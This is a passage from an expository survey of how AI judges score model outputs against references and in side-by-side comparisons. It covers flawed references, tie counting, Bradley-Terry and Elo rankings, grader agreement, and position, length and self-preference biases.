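| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
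| Fragments left in the source language | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| A neighboring passage instead of the right one | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| A neighboring passage added at the end | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced by other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Corrupting the references does little harm to a ranking if it lowers every system's score by a similar amount. Five of the seven kinds of corruption changed the order of at most 2 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems. References in a third language changed the order of up to 4 pairs. Swapped names changed the order of up to 8 pairs, with the maximum occurring under chrF and only 1 to 3 pairs changing under XCOMET and MetricX.

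The chrF result for names is suspicious. A wrong name in the reference should slightly reduce its overlap with a translation, but chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points on a scale of 100. GPT-5.5 produced the versions with swapped names and probably changed other parts of the text too. If so, the 8 reversals don't measure the effect of wrong names alone, and the results for the trained metrics may have the same problem.

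A test on naturally occurring errors was more reassuring. Kim and colleagues scored error-free passages from one human translation into German, using a second human translation as the reference. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 where the reference was also error-free and 0.910 where it had errors. But the average score from a related metric that doesn't use a reference fell even more, from 0.963 to 0.895. The passages with flawed references were apparently harder to score anyway, so the drop is little evidence that the errors misled XCOMET. None of these tests used a prompted language model as the judge, so the figures may not apply to one.

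Wrong references matter most when the models are very good. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Several of its correct answers had looked wrong at first, but when the physicists who contributed those problems checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. The researchers had asked for numerical answers instead of using learned judges, which could add errors, but an exact comparison can't correct a wrong reference.

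A simple model shows why strong models suffer most. Suppose that a share *e* of the references is wrong, that these errors are unrelated to which questions a model can answer, and that no model repeats a reference's mistake. A model that is truly right on a share *p* of the questions will then score

measured score = *p*(1 − *e*)

If 5% of references are wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time scores 93.1%, and one that is right half the time scores 47.5%. The models keep their order, but wrong references account for 4.9 of the stronger model's 6.9 points of apparent error, so someone studying its failures would mostly be studying errors in the benchmark. For the weaker model, wrong references account for only 2.5 of 52.5 points.

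The ranking of models can change if some of them repeat the reference's mistakes. This is a particular risk with unchecked machine-written references, which favor models that make the same errors as the model that wrote them.

### Right answers by another route

A correct reference can still mislead a judge if a candidate reaches the result in a different way, and this is clearest in proofs. The judge then has to verify the new argument and loses most of the advantage of having a reference.

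Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs and were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it followed a different valid path from the reference. Seven judges marked the same proofs using rubrics that the experts had revised. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

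The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Among the judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to this figure, at 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro at 74.1%. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. These pass rates hide many errors that cancel out:

| Judge | Passes among proofs the experts failed | Failures among proofs the experts passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% |
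| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly rejected about 8%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong, even though its pass rate was only 4.5 points too high. (The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.)

Judges therefore differ from experts mostly by being too lenient toward bad proofs. DeepSeek-V3, the harshest judge, rejected 12.3% of the valid proofs for all reasons combined. The rate could be much higher for valid proofs that take an unusual route, which QEDBench doesn't report separately. Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts may have missed some of these unusual proofs.

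The direction of the error depended on the subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because they penalized missing steps that specialists take for granted. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did. Making a judge uniformly stricter or more lenient would therefore make its scores more accurate in one subject and less accurate in another.

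Evaluators often try to solve the problem with instructions. The judge prompt in *PhysMaster* (2025), a paper on an AI system for physics research, makes the rubric the "sole gold standard" but doesn't require an identical derivation. QEDBench gives some reason to doubt that such wording has much effect. The experts' rubric allowed advanced theorems to be used without proof, but Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized this. If the judge had applied the new rule strictly, its marks should have moved away from the experts' marks, but the correlation only fell from 0.69 to 0.67. On ProofBench, permission to credit other approaches had helped one judge and hurt another.

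Strong judges can also rely too much on a reference. In *AgentJudgeBench*, showing the judge the correct solution lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The paper suggests that this is due to over-anchoring, meaning that the judge compares the candidate too strictly with the solution it has seen. It might, for instance, reject a different order of tool calls that works equally well.

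### When a judge should trust its own answer

A judge that always follows the reference repeats the reference's errors, but letting the judge sometimes override the reference adds the judge's own errors. The less harmful policy depends on whether the judge or the reference is more accurate.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are wrong. Suppose also that the judge answers each question itself, that its errors are independent of the references' errors, and that it never gives the same wrong answer as the reference. The table shows how often the judge's answer would differ from the reference.

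| | Judge answers 80% correctly | Judge answers 98% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right, judge wrong | 190 | 19 |
| Judge right, reference wrong | 40 | 49 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 10 | 1 |
| Total disagreements | 240 | 69 |

The weaker judge should follow the reference when the two disagree, because the reference is right in 190 of the 240 disagreements. The stronger judge is right in 49 of its 69 disagreements with the reference, so it should override the reference. Under these assumptions, overriding is the better policy once the judge makes fewer errors than the references contain. Models such as Astra probably already make fewer errors than the references on some sets of research problems.

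The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. Judges and candidates learn from similar data, so they may make the same mistake. A judge that overrides a correct reference would then accept the candidate's wrong answer, and the error would be hard to notice. On some tasks, such as questions about facts that have changed since the judge was trained, the judge should follow the reference even when it contradicts what the judge learned.

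Sending disagreements to an expert is a safer way to use them. In the example, the stronger judge would flag 69 of the 1,000 questions, including all 50 with wrong references. The weaker judge would flag the same 50, but the expert would have to check 240 questions. In practice, either judge would miss some errors because it would sometimes make the same mistake as the reference.

### Checking references, adding more, or using none

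In the largest recent audit of this kind, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent model errors, 194 came from a faulty question or reference, 95 from the marking method and only 19 from the model.

Learned judges made relatively few of the marking errors. Humanity's Last Exam uses a language-model judge, and on its physics questions the physicists attributed 4 of 98 cases to the judge and 86 to the benchmark's materials. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based marking, the marking program was at fault in 88 of 130 cases, often because it didn't recognize an equivalent formula. A learned judge can recognize equivalent formulas, which leaves bad questions and references as the main source of error.

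After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Humanity's Last Exam physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The increase alone is weak evidence that the references were wrong. The physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions. Removing 86 questions with a score of zero would raise 47.3% to about 82% even if every reference were correct. The physicists' finding that the questions were faulty is stronger evidence. An audit limited to failures also can't find wrong answers that the judge accepted because the reference was wrong, so a fair audit needs a sample of accepted answers.

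The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists checked every question and removed only one. They repaired 29 others, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same judge. Some repairs required judgment, so the two versions may differ slightly in difficulty.

An easier check is to mark the reference itself. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of complete research projects, applied its rubrics to the papers and reports that served as references. Many scored 100%, but one original paper scored 50%, and some references failed a criterion classed as essential. The benchmark's makers can then examine the low-scoring cases, where the fault could lie in the reference, the rubric or the marking.

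Using several references helps when good answers can differ in wording or approach. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compared four human translations of the same English news into Czech as references. It measured how closely six metrics' rankings of translations of each sentence matched human rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The average tau was 0.129 with the worst reference, 0.154 with the best and 0.166 when the metrics averaged their scores over all four. Adding references, including edited versions of the original translations, helped up to a total of about seven.

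Translation scholars had restructured the sentences in the most expensive reference to make the Czech more natural. This made the sentences harder for the metrics to match with machine translations, so the reference was not the most useful one. An excellent answer can therefore be only moderately useful for comparison.

For factual questions, a list of references can include different names for the same answer, such as "Peking" and "Jicheng". But if a judge accepts an answer that matches any reference, each added reference increases the risk of accepting a wrong answer. With three references per question, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 14% of questions would have at least one wrong reference. Comparing the references before the evaluation would expose many of these errors, since two experts who disagree about a date or a number can't both be right.

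Judging without a reference avoids both copied errors and over-anchoring, but how much accuracy is lost depends on the task. The loss is small in translation, where the source text already determines what the answer should mean. In Zouhar and Bojar's tests, a version of the trained metric COMET that used no reference reached a tau of 0.171, while the corresponding version with a reference reached 0.172 to 0.185, depending on the reference.

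Combining reference-based and reference-free scores has limited benefit. Kim and colleagues found that averaging XCOMET with its reference-free counterpart did not help with swapped names, because the swap does not change the reference-free score. When they took the lower of the two scores instead, the share of single-name swaps that raised the score fell from 38% to 21%, but mainly because this method ignored the reference in more than half of the passages.

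Removing the reference lowered agreement much more on Krumdick and colleagues' questions, where kappa fell from 0.69 to 0.46. As a rough estimate from their results, a set of references does more harm than good once about 48% of them are subtly wrong. This assumes that kappa falls in proportion to the share of wrong references, from 0.69 when none are wrong to 0.21 when all are, and so reaches the no-reference value of 0.46 at about 48%. For those judges, even a poor set of references was probably better than none. The threshold should be much lower for a judge that can answer nearly all of the questions itself, because correct references help it less.

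## How a judge compares an answer with the reference side by side

An evaluator can also treat the reference as just another answer. The judge receives the candidate and the reference unlabeled, and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits tasks such as writing a legal memo or designing a slide deck, where many answers can be good. A candidate can also beat the reference, which is impossible when the reference defines what counts as correct.

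The best-known example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often some files to work from, and the professional's finished product, which serves as the reference. In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated PDF guide to managing reservations. The public set has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's.

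### From two answers to one result

A side-by-side comparison has four steps:

1. Hide the authorship by removing names and labels that show who produced each answer.
2. Present the pair in both orders, because judges often favor one position.
3. Record a win, a tie or a loss for the candidate.
4. Combine the results over many tasks into a rate or a ranking.

It is rarely possible to hide completely who wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some experts may have guessed which answer came from a model.

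*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of open-ended questions about climate change, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each pair of answers in three rounds, with both orders shown in each round. An answer won if it received a majority of the six verdicts, and otherwise the result was a tie. A judge that always prefers the first answer would split its verdicts three to three, so its bias would produce ties instead of false wins. A tie can therefore mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge was inconsistent.

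A method that requires less computation is to show each pair once and put the candidate first in half of the comparisons. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) balanced positions in *Joules-to-GDP* when they ran GDPval's tasks with a model as the judge. Balancing cancels a preference for one position on average, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

Human comparisons take a lot of time. For GDPval, each model produced three answers to every task, and three experts compared each answer with the professional's. The resulting 1,980 comparisons per model took over an hour each on average, so testing one model required about 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI therefore also built an automated grader.

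### How to count ties

The win rate is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins. Evaluators treat ties in three ways. They can leave them out of the wins (the strict win rate), count each as half a win, or count each as a full success (the win-or-tie rate). Suppose two models each face the reference 100 times:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Strict win rate | Ties as half | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
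| Model A | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Model A beats the reference more often, but model B has a much higher win-or-tie rate because its answers are less often worse than the reference. The win-or-tie rate is more relevant to a company that wants to replace existing work with something at least as good. The strict win rate is more relevant if switching is so costly that only better work would justify it.

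If a tie counts as half a win, two equally good sides always score 50%. Their win-or-tie rate, however, depends on how often the judge calls a tie. With 10% ties, each side wins 45% of the time, so both have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. Patwardhan and colleagues draw a "parity line" at 50% wins plus ties in a later conference poster for *GDPval*. A model slightly above that line may still lose to the professionals more often than it beats them. The best model on the poster, at about 74%, would have beaten the professionals more often than it lost to them unless nearly half of its comparisons were ties.

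The labels on reported win rates can also be unreliable. Patwardhan and colleagues define GPT-5's "win rate" as the share of its deliverables that experts rated better than the human's, and give it as 39.0%. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives GPT-5 38.8% for "wins or ties". Wins alone can't exceed wins plus ties on the same data, so the 39.0% probably includes ties. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. OpenAI's product announcements use the wins-plus-ties rate, which is more flattering. That rate was 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

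### From pairs to a ranking

When there are many models, an evaluator may want one scale for all of them, even if some pairs have never met. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose that two models, A and B, and a human professional, C, meet in pairs, with 90 comparisons for each pair:

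| Pair | Result | Share won by the first | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–30 | 2/3 | 2 to 1 |
| B against C | 60–30 | 2/3 | 2 to 1 |
| A against C | 72–18 | 4/5 | 4 to 1 |

Strengths of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C fit these results exactly. Their exponentials are 4, 2 and 1, so the formula gives A a probability of 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 of beating B and 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5 of beating C. As *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) explains, the model assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 2-to-1 favorite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favorite over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favorite over C. An evaluator who accepts this assumption could skip comparing A with C.

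Only differences between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a different scale:

rating = constant + 400 × log₁₀(exp(s))

Doubling the odds therefore adds about 120 points. If C has a rating of 1,000, B has 1,120 and A has 1,241.

A rating gap can be converted back into a win rate. In *CLINB*, the model judge rated GPT-5 at 1,150 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1,135, a 15-point gap that corresponds to GPT-5 winning about 52% of the time. The human experts rated Claude 209 points above GPT-5, so they would prefer Claude's answer about 77% of the time.

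The basic Bradley-Terry model has no ties, so evaluators have to decide how to enter them. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simple rules. Suppose A beats B 30 times, loses 10 times and ties 60 times:

| Rule | Adjusted result | A's win probability | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 30–10 | 75% | 191 |
| Half a win to each | 60–40 | 60% | 70 |
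| A full win to each | 90–70 | 56% | 44 |

Dropping ties measures only how often each model wins when the judge sees a difference, so it can make two nearly indistinguishable models look far apart. The usual choice is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Chess does this, as *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) notes, and so does *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides.

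Other versions of the model predict ties directly. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, the judge calls a tie when the difference it perceives is below a threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this version and another by Davidson. In both, ties are most likely between competitors of similar strength. This seems more realistic than splitting the points, but Davidson's version performed unexpectedly poorly in the tests in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model*. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) also found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws. When ties are common, it is safer to publish the counts of wins, ties and losses along with the ratings.

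### When preferences go in circles

The Bradley-Terry model always produces a ranking, even if the preferences have no consistent order. Suppose the preferences are intransitive, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 60 to 30. Each competitor has won half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for each pair, although the actual split is two to one.

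Comparing some pairs more often than others can change the ratings. Suppose the evaluator runs three times as many comparisons between A and B, and A wins 180 to 90. The preferences are the same as before, but the fitted ranking is now A, then C, then B. A is rated about 33 Elo points above C only because A was compared with B more often, even though C beat A in two-thirds of their comparisons.

Circular preferences don't have to come from careless judging. Imagine three experts who each rank three reports consistently but care about different qualities:

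| Expert's priority | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B, C |
| Evidence | B, C, A |
| Presentation | C, A, B |

Two of the three experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority has no favorite, because the reports are good in different ways.

*CLINB* may show something similar. Huebscher and colleagues collected 8,654 human preferences between answers and drew a graph for each question, with an arrow for each preference. In most graphs, one could follow the arrows from any answer to nearly any other and back. For one question about a climate model, the researchers attribute the loop mostly to raters who prioritized different criteria. But each pair of answers received only about two votes on average, and two raters who disagree are enough to create arrows in both directions. The loops therefore show that the preferences were inconsistent or uncertain, but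 not that loops would remain in a larger sample.

With models as judges, averaging over many questions seems to remove most of the cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared whole models with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and found few cases in which three models beat one another in a circle. Inconsistency was greater among models of similar quality, where users most need a ranking. The paper also ranked the models separately with each of 20 models as the fixed opponent, and the order depended strongly on the opponent. Rankings in GDPval could also depend on the opponent, because every model is compared with a human professional. Experts might not prefer the model with the higher win rate against professionals if they compared two models' work directly.

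### What 65.7% agreement means

GDPval's automated grader is a judge based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, both deliverables and a rubric that experts wrote and revised with a model's help, and it picks the better deliverable. To test it, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if it favored the model, 0 if it favored the human and 0.5 for a tie. With H for the expert's score and A for the grader's, they calculated

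agreement = mean of (1 − |H − A|)

Two verdicts score 1 for agreement if they are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if only one is a tie. The grader's average agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' average agreement with one another was 70.8%. The grader's figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which it could not reliably grade, in some cases because they required internet access.

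The gap of five points is larger than it sounds, because even a grader that ignores the answers can score 50% or more on this measure. A grader that always outputs "tie" gets 0.5 when the expert has a preference and 1 when the expert calls a tie, so its agreement can't fall below 50%. If experts call a tie 10% of the time, its agreement is 55%. A grader that picks the winner by coin flip has an expected agreement of 50%. The real grader scores 15.7 points above the coin flip, and the experts score 20.8 points above it.

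A grader that always picks the human's work can reach much more than 50% agreement. Its agreement is 100% minus the model's win rate (counting ties as half), so the weaker the model, the better the grader looks. The table shows this for four models from the GDPval paper and for GPT-5.5, treating the published rates as wins with no ties. The last column shows how often two people would agree if each voted for the model at its overall win rate without looking at the work.

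| Model | Rate against the professionals | Always says "tie" | Always picks the human | Two people voting blindly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 78% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 50% | 64.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 50% | 61.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% | 52.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 50% | 15.1% | 74% |

The paper gives one more rate, 29.1% for o4-mini. Across the five models with stated rates, a grader that always picked the human's work would average about 67% agreement, slightly above the real grader's 65.7%. This comparison is rough because the paper also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose rates it doesn't state. Still, 65.7% agreement is not enough to establish that the grader can tell good work from bad.

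Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the least capable models, both between the grader and the experts and among the experts themselves. They attribute this to weak models' work being easier to distinguish from a professional's and to experts being less likely to prefer it. The table shows that the second reason is enough to produce the pattern. Two people who voted at random, but preferred each model's work as often as the experts did, would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o and only 50% about Claude Opus 4.1. High agreement on weak models is therefore poor evidence that the grader judges them more skillfully. By the same logic, agreement should rise again for models that beat the professionals most of the time, such as GPT-5.5.

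The experts' agreement with one another is more informative. They agreed 70.8% of the time, while blind voters would agree about 59% of the time on average across the same five models. The experts evidently share some view of which particular deliverables are better, though they still disagree often.

Correcting for chance would help show whether the grader's scores reflect this view. Patwardhan and colleagues consider Cohen's kappa and similar statistics less suitable because their scores are ordered (loss, tie, win). But weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and with equal steps between the scores, its observed agreement equals the mean of 1 − |H − A|. A simpler check is to report agreement separately for the comparisons that experts said the model won and those they said it lost. A grader that always picks the human's work would have 0% agreement on the model's wins.

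The experts' agreement is also a useful baseline for each model. The grader came closest to that baseline on models from companies other than OpenAI, and Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that the grader favors answers like its own.

Zeinali and colleagues checked a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on deliverables from the open model GLM 5.2. In 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%), the judge and human experts agreed on whether GLM 5.2 had lost. This rate looks better than that of GDPval's grader, but with so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%. The measure also differs from GDPval's because it treats wins and ties as the same result.

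### Correct or merely preferred

A judge that compares an answer with the reference side by side decides which is better. This is a preference, which depends on style, format and completeness as well as correctness, whereas checking whether the answer matches the reference mainly tests correctness. In the Beijing example, "It used to be called Peking" matches the reference, so a side-by-side judge has to call a tie or choose between them on wording.

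GDPval's experts often considered presentation as well as content. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written reasons and recorded broken formatting in 5.05% of GPT-5's samples and factual errors in 2.22%. They then wrote a longer prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout of its files. The new prompt removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from better content, but a reader who saw only the win rate might think the model had become better at accounting or law.

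The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text and 45% to 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files. Claude's skill at layout probably explains part of this gap, but the tasks also differ between file types, because some occupations rarely produce slides.

In *ReFigBench*, human preferences differ more clearly from scores on a written rubric. Fan and colleagues wanted slides that looked right and were easy to edit. A special slide-making procedure usually removed the connectors that join boxes in an editable diagram. In three of five setups, the procedure lowered the score on a rubric that gave a quarter of the points to editability. Human judges still preferred its slides in most matchups, even though they also received a summary of each slide's editable objects.

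Preferences can also reflect what the judges are used to. *CLINB*'s model judge ranked GPT-5 first, while the human experts ranked it last of the five systems they compared. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the experts had grown used to Gemini's style while helping write the benchmark's answers. The experts also penalized GPT-5 for its lack of images, which the senior scientists on the project considered secondary. The scientists sided with the model judge on GPT-5, but they examined only 72 comparisons, all chosen because the judge and the experts had disagreed. Their ratings had margins of error of more than 100 points, so it is unclear which ranking is better.

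An answer that loses to the reference may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to new experts, who rated the model's work better than the human's in about 23% of ratings, acceptable but weaker in nearly half, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Catastrophic errors accounted for about 3% of all ratings. The win rate counts all of these deliverables as the same kind of loss.

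Checking against the reference is the better choice when it is clear what counts as an error, as with a numerical answer or a fact in a medical record. It estimates how often the model is right, which a win rate can't do. Side-by-side comparison is more useful for choosing between two drafts, or for finding out whether clients would prefer a model's report to the one they get now. The result of that comparison depends on who wrote the reference. GLM 5.2 matched or beat professionals who had worked without AI about twice as often as it matched or beat those who had used it. For work that has to be both correct and well presented, an evaluator can first reject answers with serious errors and then compare the rest side by side.

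## Biases that enter the judge's verdict

A judge is biased if something other than the quality of an answer systematically changes its verdict. To test for a bias, an evaluator changes one thing that shouldn't matter, such as which answer comes first, and keeps the answers the same. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. This test needs no human labels, but it can't show which verdict, if either, was right.

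### The order of the answers

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measured how strongly eight judges favored one position by swapping the order of the answers. The judges were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The test set, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Swapping changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, and 12% to 15% for the MiniMax judges. More accurate judges were less affected, but swapping still changed 14.7% of verdicts for the newest MiniMax release.

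Other tests have found higher rates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. The rates aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how close the answers are and on how the test counts ties.

Some verdicts flip only because of noise when the order of the two answers is swapped. If a judge picks answer A with probability *p* in either order, and its two choices are independent, the verdict flips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found an average flip rate of 55% for judges from four model families released in 2024, and 79% for Gemma 2. Noise alone can't explain rates this high. These judges picked the first answer 78% of the time.

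The position a judge favors can depend on the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The judges usually favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, but only 7% when it came after.

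Judging each pair in both orders and counting a flipped verdict as a tie cancels the judge's preference for a position, but it doubles the number of judgments and loses information. Suppose a judge chooses by position in 30% of pairs, and model A wins 70% of the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, A still leads, but its overall win rate is only 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%, or 64%.

Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges call a tie made them less consistent in six of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's share of inconsistent pairs rose from 27% to 39%, often because it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1's share rose from 53% to 70%, even though it almost never called a tie.

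The tie option worked better when the judges assessed each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries first. Adding both the option and the written analysis to criterion-by-criterion judging reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. However, the judges then called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%, so their verdicts became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

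None of these studies compared flip rates with and without a reference solution. A reference should reduce flips when it shows which answer is right, because the judge can then base its choice on correctness instead of position. Krumdick and colleagues' results fit this, since human references greatly improved GPT-4o's choices between answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. A reference should help less when both answers are correct, or when the judge relies on its own answer instead.

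### Length

A judge has a length bias if it favors longer answers for their length rather than their content. Length and content are hard to separate because longer answers often contain more. One test is to add words that carry no information. When Yang and colleagues added a stock passage of padding to answers in LLMBar, they measured a bias of 55% for Qwen3 1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax judges.

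Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of the summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner. They then set a target of 10% of the article's length and had the models rewrite their summaries until the word counts were close enough. After this, the longer summary won 57%. Instructing the models to meet the target would not have been enough alone, since 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target.

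The drop from 74% to 57% isn't a pure measure of bias, because a longer summary can include more facts and rewriting may have changed the content as well as the length. A length limit is reasonable for news summaries, but a legal memo may need to be long.

People can also prefer longer answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare answers from four AI systems. When a system's answer was longer, it won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness, and this held for all four systems. Longer medical answers may be better, but if the physicians were partly responding to length, a judge that agrees with them could still have a length bias.

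These studies didn't test whether a reference helps. A reference should help when the judge only checks a short final answer, because padding doesn't change whether a number matches. It helps less in a side-by-side comparison, where the reference is one of the two competing answers. Reference-based judges can also accept answers with no content, which matters when their verdicts are used as a training reward.

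### A model's own answers

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that usually prefers its own answers may be right. Awuni and colleagues separated bias from answer quality by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same model family's answers. If Qwen judges prefer Qwen's answers only because they are good, judges from other families should also prefer them.

| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate with a judge from the same family | Average win rate with the other judges |
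|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Judges favored their own model family by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, would have given 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest.

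Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, a judge gave words in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave words in other answers. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This result is consistent with judges favoring text they can predict easily, but doesn't prove that they do.

Confusion can also look like self-preference. A judge that couldn't answer a question may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's and kept the opponent the same. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 28.8%. Only the 6.5-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

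Across 16 mostly older models, this kind of uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. But some large effects remained, such as Gemma 2 9B favoring its own inferior answers by 23 points on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

The effect also varies among current models. *K-Bench*, by Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), tests nine models on 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service. Three judges scored the results from 0 to 10 without seeing the models' names. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested. The table compares Sol's scores with those of the other two judges. The averages for the eight other models are calculated from the published means.

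| Judge | GPT-5.6 Sol's work | Average for the eight other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 5.05 | 2.85 |
| Average of the other two judges | 8.11 | 6.09 | 2.02 |

All three judges rated Sol's work above average, but the gap was 0.83 points larger in Sol's own ratings than in the other judges' ratings. The same calculation gives only 0.11 for Grok 4.5. Subtracting the other judges' gap from Sol's removes the effects of Sol's general strictness and the quality of its work, as long as the other judges assess that quality correctly.

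This was enough to decide first place. Sol led Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points in the combined scores, although the other two judges ranked Claude first. Sol gave Claude's work 6.40, while the others gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Sol may have found real errors that the other judges missed, but we can't tell without human marks.

### Judges and physicians on the same answers

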